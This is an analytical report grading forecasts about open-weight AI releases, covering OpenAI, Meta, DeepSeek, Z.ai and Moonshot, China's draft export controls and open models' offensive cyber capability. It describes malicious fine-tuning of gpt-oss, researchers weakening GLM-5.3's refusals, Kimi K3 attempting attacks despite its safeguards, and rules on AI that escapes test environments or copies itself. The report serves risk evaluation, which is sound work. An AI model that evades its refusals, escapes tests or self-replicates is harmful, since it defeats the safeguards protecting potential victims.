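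As evidence for the 2018 prediction, the State of AI Report cited OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's decision to keep its research private by default. The prediction was right about the direction, but OpenAI cited the risk of misuse rather than rivalry between countries, and it published the full model within the year.

The o1 prediction's grade is the best supported. DeepSeek-R1 beat o1 on two mathematics tests and a software test, which is enough to count as "a range". Private tests were less favourable, but a version of Qwen3 also scored higher than o1 on Epoch AI's general index within the year, so the hit doesn't depend only on those three public benchmarks.

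The prediction about the US administration is harder to accept as a hit. The State of AI Report's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* had described a strong hit as a major frontier laboratory releasing, or committing to release, an open model at or near the frontier and explicitly justifying this by American competitiveness, access to policymakers or national strategy. OpenAI's gpt-oss did not qualify, because it came out before the prediction and was a tier below the frontier. A routine research release would not qualify either.

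The evidence given for the published grade is weights from the start-up Poolside, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, a promise of open weights from Reflection AI, and support by major laboratories for open-weight advocacy. It does not show that any of these releases was near the frontier or that its developer wanted to please the administration. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) confirms the advocacy, describing a letter of 24 July that Microsoft organised and 235 companies signed, with OpenAI joining late. But a company can sign such a letter without releasing a model, and two days earlier Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described both companies warning policymakers about powerful open weights.

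Manifold traders gave the same prediction a 15% chance in March 2026. Under the State of AI Report's own rules, it could earn the better grade of "partial", which includes cases where the trend was right but the actor was wrong.

The leaderboard prediction came true in a narrow sense when Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 took first place for web development on Arena, formerly called LMArena. It was graded with the caveat that this was a lead on one task. The State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* had also asked whether a Chinese model could stay first long enough to change how the market saw it, which is much harder to achieve.

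Across all subjects, the State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses among 69 graded predictions. The success rate is 48% counting only full hits, or 57% with half credit for partials. Many of the predictions were of unusual events, so a rate near one half is better than it sounds. The report acknowledges that it grades its own predictions and advises suspicion of the partials. On openness, the hits deserve more suspicion than the partials. Only two of the ten predictions from 2025 earned a hit, and both are in the table above. Changing the one about the US administration to a partial would barely affect the overall record, but it would reduce the 2025 hits from two to one.

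None of the nine predictions for 2027 is about a developer publishing weights, but one is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed frontier model.

### A frontier open model on 3 December 2026

Doubleword, a company that sells services for running AI models, forecast that open models would catch up with closed ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index on about 3 December 2026, roughly six months after the forecast was published. Its founder, Jamie Dborin, fitted a straight line to the lag, which had been shrinking since around summer 2024, and extended it to zero. Doubleword may benefit from enthusiasm about open models, but Dborin was open about the forecast's weakness. He joked about cashing in his pension, then reported that the average gap across 18 measures was flat and that most gaps outside coding were growing moderately.

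No open model had reached the frontier by that day. In Raschka's figures, which use a related index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still 31 points behind Claude Fable 5.2.

Lag figures from yaroslavvb, for the same index that Doubleword used, show how sensitive such a date is to the choice of models. DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind in December 2024, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind in April 2026. A straight line through those two points reaches zero in September 2026. Replacing V4 Pro with GLM-5.2, which was 3.4 months behind in June, moves the date to about the end of March 2027. Doubleword's line is steadier because it uses more points, but its date still depends on a few releases.

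If the straight line continued for another year, it would also pass zero and put open models months ahead of closed ones. The lag is much more likely to level off, because developers that distill closed models have to wait until those models are on sale, and even developers that work independently need time to reproduce a new method.

Sentinel, a group of forecasters that watches for global catastrophes, predicted almost the same date for an easier target. In April 2026, its average forecast for an open model as capable as Claude Mythos was 15 December 2026, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. The target was a fixed level, so closed developers could move ahead without making the forecast wrong. But "Mythos-level", like "frontier", can mean different things depending on the test. By August, GLM-5.3 had almost reached that level at building browser exploits but was further behind on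 Epoch AI's combined cyber measure.

A later Sentinel forecast gave a 73% chance of a Chinese model with an ECI score of at least 160 by March 2027. This forecast is much easier to check, but it covers all Chinese models, including closed ones.

### Expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments). *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports its findings from late 2025, which cover coding tests, hiring, company valuations and data centres, but not open models. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a later round on AI's impact on society, the arrival of human-level AI and the length of tasks that models can complete. Neither report gives an expert probability to compare with the 15% on Metaculus.

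The AI Digest survey for 2025, whose results Epoch AI analysed, didn't ask its 421 forecasters about openness either, but its question about revenue is indirectly relevant. The median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Closed developers were selling far more than expected in the year DeepSeek gave R1 away, which is further evidence against Sernau's forecast about what customers would pay for.

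## American developers: forecasts that they would stop releasing weights

Forecasts about the lag assume that somebody will keep publishing strong models. In March 2023 Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and then its chief scientist, predicted that everyone would soon see publishing such models as a mistake. A year later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company would stop publishing its models if they became too dangerous.

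### Sutskever's prediction

Just after OpenAI announced GPT-4, Sutskever told The Verge that in a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI is just not wise" (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*). He argued that models were becoming more powerful, that at some point it would be easy to cause great harm with one, and that a developer would then be right not to disclose it.

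When asked why OpenAI had published so little about GPT-4, Sutskever gave competition as the main reason. He said the model had taken almost the whole company a very long time to build, and many others wanted to build one too. Safety was "not yet as salient a reason", but he thought it would become more important.

He therefore predicted that people would come to agree with him and that safety would overtake competition as a reason for secrecy. Neither is quite a prediction that companies would stop publishing weights. A company might think publication unwise but publish because its rivals did, or it might stop simply to make more money.

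Sutskever also told Vincent that OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to share its research openly. His view was more qualified in a private 2016 email, which Willison quotes. He wrote that sharing everything was right in the short and possibly medium term, because it helped with recruitment, but that it would make sense to be less open as AI got closer.

Some of Vincent's other interviewees disagreed with the new policy. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI said that people have trouble working out where a model will fail if they can't see what it was trained on. Sutskever accepted that it was useful for outsiders to study models, and OpenAI gave some academic institutions access for that purpose. Jess Whittlestone, a policy researcher, thought OpenAI had good reasons for secrecy but didn't want individual companies to make such decisions alone.

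### OpenAI publishes weights again

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, less than two and a half years after the interview and after Sutskever had left the company. PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable* had described the plan that April and noted that open models from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek were becoming more popular. Competition was probably one reason for the release, though it had been OpenAI's main reason for secrecy in 2023.

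According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked two questions before the release:

1. Could an attacker fine-tune the larger model until it reached OpenAI's "High" capability level in biology and chemistry, or in cyber?
2. Would publishing it significantly raise the biological capabilities available from open models?

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could, which they called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and used reinforcement learning to train the model on them with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking exercises in an environment where it could write and run code.

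The fine-tuned model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the High level in both areas. gpt-oss might slightly increase what open models could do in biology, but on most of the tests another open model already scored about as well. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and agreed that the model had not reached High. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

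OpenAI's test was much better than checking whether the model refused dangerous requests, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. OpenAI also used its own training methods, which few attackers could match. But the result applies only to the methods of August 2025. Attackers may find better ways to fine-tune the model or connect it to better tools, and OpenAI can't recall the weights it has released. OpenAI was also judging its own product, and it tested for only two kinds of danger.

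Another weakness of the question about advancing the open frontier is that the answer depends on what others have already published. If ten developers in turn each release a model that scores two points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge, each can fairly call its own contribution small, even though together they have raised the score by 20 points.

Sutskever's argument was about powerful models, so the release of gpt-oss is weaker evidence against it than it might seem. OpenAI considered gpt-oss too weak to cause the worst kinds of harm, and it kept GPT-5, which came out the same month, closed.

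### Zuckerberg's two conditions

Zuckerberg strongly favoured open release but had not promised to publish everything. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2024, he said Meta would withhold a model if there were "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" and the company felt that publishing it would be irresponsible.

His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked what such a change might be. Zuckerberg said that was hard to answer in the abstract and would depend on which bad behaviours Meta could not mitigate. Patel pointed out that people with the weights could undo the mitigation by fine-tuning. Zuckerberg agreed that this was a problem, but he worried more about an untrustworthy government or company having a much stronger AI than anyone else. He argued that if good AI were widely available, an attacker with a weaker system would have less success against defenders with stronger ones.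 He said he didn't know whether this was also true of biological weapons.

Patel then asked whether Meta would give away a perfectly safe model that had cost $10 billion. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg replied. He expected Meta to spend tens of billions of dollars or more on AI, so if outsiders found a way to run its models 10% more cheaply, the company would save billions. He also did not want Meta to depend on other companies' closed models the way its phone apps depend on Apple and Google.

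Meta had never published the code for Instagram, because Instagram was a product. Zuckerberg said that if the model became more of the product, the decision to release its weights would be harder, since Meta would be turning its own product into a commodity. He didn't think that had happened yet.

He had therefore said that either a dangerous capability or a change in the business could end open releases at Meta, and the change in the business came first.

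### Meta's written thresholds

Patel had wanted Meta to write down in advance what would stop a release. The company committed to this at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 and published its *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025 (Meta, 2025). The framework covers cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons. In one threat scenario, an AI attacks popular, well-protected software by finding and exploiting unknown flaws that human experts would need at least a month to find.

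| Risk level | What the model would do | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Uniquely enable someone to carry out a threat scenario, with no way to reduce the risk | Stop development |
| High | Give significant help towards a scenario, but not enough to carry it out | Do not release; add safeguards |
| Moderate | Give no significant help | Release |

In Meta's framework, "release" includes selling access to a model that stays on Meta's servers. Meta considers safeguards together with how it plans to release a model, so the same model could be at the moderate risk level on Meta's servers, where the company can monitor users, and at the high risk level as a download. The framework can therefore prevent Meta from publishing a model's weights while allowing it to offer the model as a service.

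The thresholds depended heavily on judgement. Meta acknowledged that nobody could yet reliably quantify "significant" help, and it left the final assessment to senior staff. The thresholds also covered only outcomes that people could not already achieve with existing tools, so if another company's open model made an attack possible, the same ability in a Meta model might no longer count as new. The Center for AI Policy welcomed Meta's admission that some models might be too dangerous to release, but criticised the company for considering only misuse by people and not what AI agents might do themselves.

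Meta later replaced this document with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The new version adds loss of control as a risk. Its test is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, a lower threshold than the earlier "uniquely enable". In 2025 Meta wrote that it intended to continue openly releasing models. The same passage in the new version omits that sentence but still describes the benefits of sharing weights.

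### From Llama 3.1 to the letter of July 2025

When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Zuckerberg forecast in a published letter that Llama models would become the most advanced in the industry from the following year. He also expected the release to be an "inflection point" after which most developers would mainly use open source, in a passage quoted in Willison's *3 items tagged “mark-zuckerberg”*. Willison also records that Zuckerberg told investors in January 2025 that Llama 3 was meant to make open models competitive and that the goal for Llama 4 was "to lead".

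Neither forecast came true. Meta published the weights of two Llama 4 models in April 2025 and previewed a larger one, Behemoth. Llama 4 scored lower on Epoch AI's index than OpenAI's o1, a closed model released four months earlier. The first open model to match o1's score was Alibaba's, that July. Closed models kept about 80% of use in Nagle's research.

Some critics alleged that Llama 4's training data contained benchmark answers. According to *Life After Llama*, Meta then bought 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data, for $14.3 billion in June 2025 and made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer. Meta also offered researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

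At the end of July, Zuckerberg wrote in another letter that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced. This sounded like his 2024 condition about dangerous capabilities, but Meta's newest models had just disappointed people, so it is hard to believe that they had become too powerful to release.

The commercial explanation fits the timing better. Griffin and Wagner report in *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* that after the reorganisation Meta began to prioritise proprietary models that it could charge people to use. Zuckerberg may have been sincere about safety, since he was writing about future systems, but in the summer of 2025 Meta had a clear business reason to publish less, and there was no public evidence of a new danger.

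### Muse Spark as a closed model

Muse Spark, the first model from the reorganised group, came out on 8 April 2026. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) confirms that it was proprietary, although Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open models.

Three weeks later Meta released its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which contains the best evidence for a safety motive. Before adding safeguards, Meta could not rule out that the model would materially help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and rated it "high risk". Meta then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and set up systems to detect persistent misuse and monitor suspicious users over time. With these safeguards, it judged the risk "moderate or lower" and released the model inside its Meta AI assistant.

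Meta can't monitor people who run a model on their own computers, and those people can train away its refusals. The same safeguards would therefore have been much weaker if Meta had published Muse Spark's weights in April. On this evidence, Meta had a good safety reason to keep the model closed, whatever the company's original motive was.

How much danger it prevented is less clear. Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open-source models on some of the most difficult steps in making and using such weapons. The scores for the strongest of the three were close to Muse Spark's:

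| Test | Muse Spark | Strongest open model |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Practical execution | 92.0 | 92.0 |

Someone looking for help with a biological weapon could already download a model that did slightly better than Muse Spark on Meta's own test. Releasing Muse Spark's weights would have made more of a difference in chemistry.

General capability also can't explain Meta's decision to withhold Muse Spark's weights. According to SemiAnalysis, the model trailed on most benchmarks behind DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, two open-weight models released around the same time.

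### Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a model of about 30 billion weights distilled from Muse Spark. It can run on a good home computer. Mynavi News' *Meta、PCで動く300億パラメータAI「Muse Glimmer」公開 AIモデルのオープン化を再加速* (2026) explains that the full version needs more than 55 gigabytes of memory, but that Meta compressed the language model's weights to less than 20 gigabytes by storing each with about four bits. Meta released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows nearly any commercial use.

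On the same day, Zuckerberg published a long essay arguing, as he had to Patel in 2024, against putting superintelligence under the control of a few institutions. The argument also suited Meta's market position. AFP's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026) notes that light regulation of open models in the United States would help the company against both its closed American rivals and its Chinese ones.

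Meta also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI* (2026). A little over nine weeks later, on 15 October, it released Muse Spark Open, a version of that model with 816 billion weights, of which it uses 42 billion at a time. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that the model can run on two high-end Macs.

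Six months earlier, Meta had relied partly on monitoring to bring Muse Spark below the high-risk level, but it could not monitor the new release that way. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance with its new Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Meta gave the open version more safety training because people can modify and deploy such models on their own, and that Meta says the model then passed its release criteria. The added training helps only if it is hard to undo. A test like the one Wallace and colleagues ran on gpt-oss would be the natural way to check, and passing Meta's criteria is more reassuring if Meta fine-tuned the model as an attacker would.

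The release is easier to explain commercially. Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports that Meta kept its stronger Muse Wonder models on its own servers. In Meta's own results, Muse Spark Open trailed Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on one coding test, 76.4 to 85, but led on a test of tool use. Zuckerberg had told Patel in 2024 that Meta would not be giving away much of an advantage if other competitive models were available, and by October 2026 anyone could download a competitive model.

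The licence also protects Meta's sales. A business with more than $20 million in yearly revenue needs a separate agreement before it can sell access to the model, as Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* explains. DeepSeek's licences have no such limit. Meta's rule stops large cloud companies from reselling the model without an agreement, but it doesn't prevent terrorists from using the model.

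### Nvidia and Amazon

Other American companies had business reasons to publish weights in 2026. Nvidia, which released Nemotron 3 Ultra, earns its money mainly from chips. Running a large open model requires chips, so giving one away can increase demand for Nvidia's products. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, so releasing the weights can reduce demand for theirs.

Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December to fill the gap it had seen in the market, which is a commercial reason rather than a safety one. Amazon also rents out computers, so it can profit when customers run a free model.

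These releases make the supply of American open models less dependent on Meta. They are also easier to predict than Meta's policy, because Nvidia and Amazon have less to lose by giving a model away. But both could stop releasing weights if their models became dangerous, or if selling access to them became a bigger part of the business.

### Scoring the forecasts

The table shows three American developers that kept their strongest models closed. Google did too, while publishing smaller open-weight models under the name Gemma.

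| Developer | Closed models | Weaker models with open weights | Did it cite danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, GPT-5 | gpt-oss | Yes for GPT-4, but Sutskever ranked it below competition |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | Muse Glimmer, Muse Spark Open | In general terms, in July 2025 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | None | Yes, in warnings to policymakers about powerful open weights |

Sutskever was wrong about how opinion would change. Almost four years after the interview, it is far from obvious to everyone that publishing weights is unwise, and his former company signed the July 2026 industry letter supporting open models. "Everyone" was probably an exaggeration, but even a milder prediction of broad agreement within the industry would have been wrong.

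Read as a forecast about behaviour, his statement was more accurate for the strongest models than for the rest. The leading American companies withhold the weights of their best models, but they were mostly doing so already in March 2023. Since then, OpenAI has resumed publishing weights after a break of almost six years, and Meta has published a version of a model that it first kept closed.

His expectation that safety would become the main reason for secrecy is only partly right. Danger now influences decisions about releasing weights in ways it did not in 2023. OpenAI tested whether it could turn gpt-oss into a weapon before publishing it, and Meta found a serious risk in Muse Spark. But Meta had decided to build models it could charge for before it could test Muse Spark, and it published a version less than six months after reporting the risk. GPT-2, from 2019, is still the clearest case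 of an American developer withholding a language model's weights mainly because of danger.

Zuckerberg's condition about dangerous capabilities is hard to grade because he never specified the capability. If Muse Spark's high-risk rating was the "qualitative change" he had in mind, then Meta did what he had said it would by withholding the weights at first, before deciding it could make them safe enough to release. His remark about the model becoming the product was a better guide to what Meta did. It explains why Meta withheld the weights of a model that was weaker than its open rivals, and why it later released Muse Spark's weights but not Muse Wonder's.

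## Developers outside the United States, and whether dangerous capability stopped release

The strongest downloadable models of 2026 came mostly from Chinese companies, so by then forecasts about open weights were largely about China. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes speculation, dating from DeepSeek-R1's release in January 2025, that Beijing would eventually make its developers close their models. The best-known promise to keep models open predates that speculation.

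### DeepSeek's promise

In July 2024 an interviewer from the Chinese business publication 36Kr asked Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, whether DeepSeek would move from open models to closed ones, as OpenAI and the French developer Mistral had. "We will not change to closed source," Liang replied, in the translation published as ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He thought it was more important to have a strong technical ecosystem first.

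Liang argued that secrecy gives a company only temporary protection, since even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff and what they had learned. He said the company lost nothing by publishing, and that engineers enjoy seeing other people build on their work. He also had the money to be generous, because his earlier venture, the hedge fund High-Flyer, funded DeepSeek. He said the company's problem had never been money but getting advanced chips.

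Zuckerberg had said three months earlier that a dangerous capability could end Meta's open releases. Liang's answer had no such exception.

DeepSeek kept the promise with V3, R1 and, in April 2026, V4. Liang's view of secrecy also fits the months-long lags measured since. OpenAI and Mistral, the interviewer's two counterexamples, later published weights again, OpenAI with gpt-oss in August 2025 and Mistral with Mistral Large 3 that December.

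### What Chinese developers published in 2026

| Model | Developer | First available | Weights | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 24 April | April | No revenue limit |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | June | June | MIT licence |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 16 July | Promised by 27 July, published later | Custom licence |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 14 August | 28 August | Custom licence |
| Qwen Max models | Alibaba | Various dates | Not published | Access through Alibaba only |

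All the companies except Alibaba kept publishing, but on stricter terms. Transpacifica attributes Alibaba's choice to business reasons. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot wrote its own licence for Kimi K3. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. For GLM-5.3, it requires a security review of some companies that sell access to hosted models and have revenue above a set level, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* (2026). Reviewing large hosts could prevent some misuse, but a criminal running a private copy would ignore the requirement. The review also gives Z.ai some control over its biggest potential competitors.

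Hardware is a more effective barrier for most people. GLM-5.3 has about 744 billion weights and uses about 40 billion at a time. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives 217 gigabytes of memory as the minimum for running it, far more than a home computer has. But a business or a well-funded criminal group can rent suitable machines.

### Forecasts that Beijing would step in

The forecasts became more specific in July 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), Chinese officials had discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Shen (2026) reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts thought regulation might soon change. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argued in The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*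 that China would have to accept that some models will eventually become dangerous.

Nine days after the Straits Times story, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness". Some people took this as a commitment to open weights. Webster disagreed, because the same speech called for AI to be secure and controllable, and he thought the government had not yet decided how to balance the two aims.

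Webster thought cyber attacks on Chinese interests were a more plausible reason for Beijing to change its mind than dissidents with downloaded models. He doubted that officials feared such dissidents, since anyone trying to reach many people online in China has to get past identity checks and surveillance. But Beijing had good reasons to leave the developers alone. Open models spread Chinese technology abroad, undercut expensive American models, and suit companies that have too few chips to serve every customer themselves.

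The draft export controls of 16 October largely supported his guess about the motive. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes the Commerce Ministry's concern that criminals or other non-state groups could use AI to attack critical infrastructure and government systems.

The draft's size limits would affect few existing models. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the proposed limit, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Only four recent Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had reached two trillion weights. But developers plan larger models, and a smaller model could also fall under the rules if it ranked in the top ten on a single measure, such as worldwide usage.

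The planned automatic licences should cover open releases of models over these general limits, but the draft is stricter about dangerous cyber capability. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, it would ban the export of AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping from test environments or copying itself. AI that finds and exploits software flaws would need a licence. An automatic licence presumably would not allow the export of a banned model. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so it would not affect GLM-5.3, but a more capable successor might fall under the ban.

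The public had until 15 November to comment, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October, according to National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026). It was unclear whether publishing weights counted as an export under this requirement. ChinaTalk noted that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which could include open releases. It also noted that the exemption for public models gave developers a reason to publish before the rules became final.

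Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, nineteen days after registration began. The July forecasts were right that Beijing would propose controls, but anyone who expected the proposal to stop open releases at once was wrong. Thorbecke made the better short-term forecast in October, writing in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing was making clear it could cut off the supply but was not doing so.

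### Open models and OpenAI's "High" level

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and, as a precaution, treated it as having reached the company's "High" level of cyber capability. If dangerous capability stops companies from publishing weights, open developers should have started to hold back once their own models were about as good at hacking as GPT-5.3-Codex.

The two models can be compared only indirectly, through a third, Claude Opus 4.6. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* summarises a study that measured how long a task models could complete with a 50% success rate, based on the time a human expert would need. The result was 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex and 3.2 hours for Opus 4.6. According to *Import AI 452*, the study was based partly on 291 new tasks, and ten security professionals helped to estimate how long they would take. Z.ai's GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind.

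GLM-5.2 did better, matching Opus 4.6 on UK AISI's short hacking tasks. An open model had therefore probably reached GPT-5.3-Codex's level on such tasks by June, four months after OpenAI's precaution. Open models took a little longer to match Opus 4.6 on long attacks. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps on AISI's simulated company network, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. GLM-5.2 fell short of that, but Kimi K3 passed it.

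UK AISI and CAISI published the Kimi K3 result on 23 July, after Moonshot had put the model on sale but before its promised date for releasing the weights. They also reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks, but Moonshot still published the weights.

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High only as a precaution, so a matching score shows at most that these models might also belong at that level. The scores also depend on how much text a model may read and write during a task, so two models that tie under a small limit could score very differently under a larger one. When the researchers raised the limit for GPT-5.3-Codex on the tasks it had failed, its result rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5.

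Some tests make it too easy for a model to appear to match a stronger one. In April the security company AISLE gave eight models the code containing a flaw that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Claude Mythos Preview. All eight spotted it, including the smaller gpt-oss model, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. But AISLE had already done part of the work by choosing which code to show them, and finding the same flaw in a whole operating system is much harder.

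In another respect, equal scores understate the risk from an open model. Evaluators switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with the safeguards on. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 can use all the ability the evaluators measured.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's cyber capability, but only for two weeks. It put the model on its own coding service on 14 August and kept the weights until 28 August for further safety tests. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, as saying that this was, to their knowledge, the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying open weights.

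The company was fairly frank about the risk. A section of its model card, the document published with the weights, says that GLM-5.3's hacking abilities had grown faster than expected, especially in the later stages of an attack. Z.ai reported these scores:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, tasks within two hours | 29 | 105 |

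GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Claude Fable 5 on CyberGym. Diario TI's *Z.ai presenta GLM-5.3 y aplaza sus pesos por una revisión de seguridad* (2026) explains that CyberGym mostly tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw from a description, which makes the lead less alarming than it sounds. GLM-5.3 remained behind Fable 5 on the other two tests, which measure the ability to turn flaws into attacks.

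Z.ai made these gains through more post-training, without changing the base model it had used for GLM-5.2. Since GLM-5.2's weights were already public, another group with enough money and skill could have tried the same thing even if Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.3.

The added protection consisted of screening requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with the weights. The published version refused none of the 13 attack scenarios in Irregular's tests, Help Net Security reports. Anthropic's researchers weakened its refusals further while leaving most of its normal abilities intact, according to Kumari.

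A delay can also give defenders time to repair software. Z.ai, working with Chinese security teams, had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects but had publicly disclosed only 53 when it announced GLM-5.3, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Two weeks was very little time for the affected projects to fix the rest.

### An open match for Claude Mythos Preview

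Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to it because of its hacking ability. AISI had estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability, which implied that an open model would match Mythos Preview in that area between 7 August and 7 November. Epoch AI's later figure of six to seven months narrows that range to between 7 October and 7 November.

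Other forecasts were more cautious. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reported that Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. In the same article, written before GLM-5.3, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep said of Mythos's ability to build exploits, "Nothing open-weight is close to that." He knew how good open models were at the easier task of detecting flaws, because Semgrep had just found that GLM-5.2 beat Claude at detecting one common type.

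GLM-5.3's weights came out four months and three weeks after the Mythos announcement. The evidence that it had caught up is strongest for building exploits:

| Test | Claude Mythos Preview | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Complete browser exploits | 56 of 410 attempts | GLM-5.3: 50 of 410 |
| Simulated network, average progress | 22 of 32 steps | Kimi K3: 17 |
| Simulated network, finished attacks | 3 of 10 runs | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 |

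The success rates in the first row are 13.7% and 12.2%, a difference that could easily be luck. Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown flaws in a browser and combine them into a working attack. In a separate exercise, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from publicly known flaws in eight hours, for about $20 and 20 minutes of human attention.

The network results are weaker evidence against a match than they look. With only ten runs per model, the difference between one success and three could be chance. Kimi K3 is also a poor test of the question, since it scored only 32% on ExploitBench. But GLM-5.3 completed only three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios, which involve similar work.

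Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months comes from a combined cyber index, which covers a wider range of tasks. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives late January to late February, around when GPT-5.3-Codex and Opus 4.6 were released. Counting back from Epoch's publication in mid-October gives mid-March to mid-April, which just includes the release of Mythos Preview. Lags are normally measured from release, so GLM-5.3 was probably still less capable than Mythos Preview on cyber tasks in general.

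Mythos Preview also improved. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* (2026) reports that a later version finished the network attack in six of ten runs and was the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system. A forecaster who predicted a "Mythos-level" open model by December 2026 was therefore right about browser exploits and probably wrong about long attacks, particularly if the later version is the standard.

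### Whether the release was a disaster

In April, Rob Wiblin of the *80,000 Hours* podcast said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. Anthropic warned that the consequences could be severe if such capabilities spread. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, treats GLM-5.3 as a test of these warnings. A few weeks earlier, he had written that "by all measures" the model had crossed the Mythos threshold, that little had visibly changed, and that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open from the start.

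"By all measures" was too strong, given Epoch's index. By the time GLM-5.3's weights appeared, the organisations that Anthropic had given early access to Mythos had had almost five months to look for flaws and fix them. A quiet September is some evidence that the August release was manageable, but it is much weaker evidence of what criminals would have done with the same ability in April.

A wave of serious software flaws and reported hacks followed in October, and people named it "Black October". At the end of the month, Lambert still mostly held to his view, but he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. The wave is hard to attribute to open models because better closed models were available by then, and defenders are often the first to find the flaws that get disclosed.

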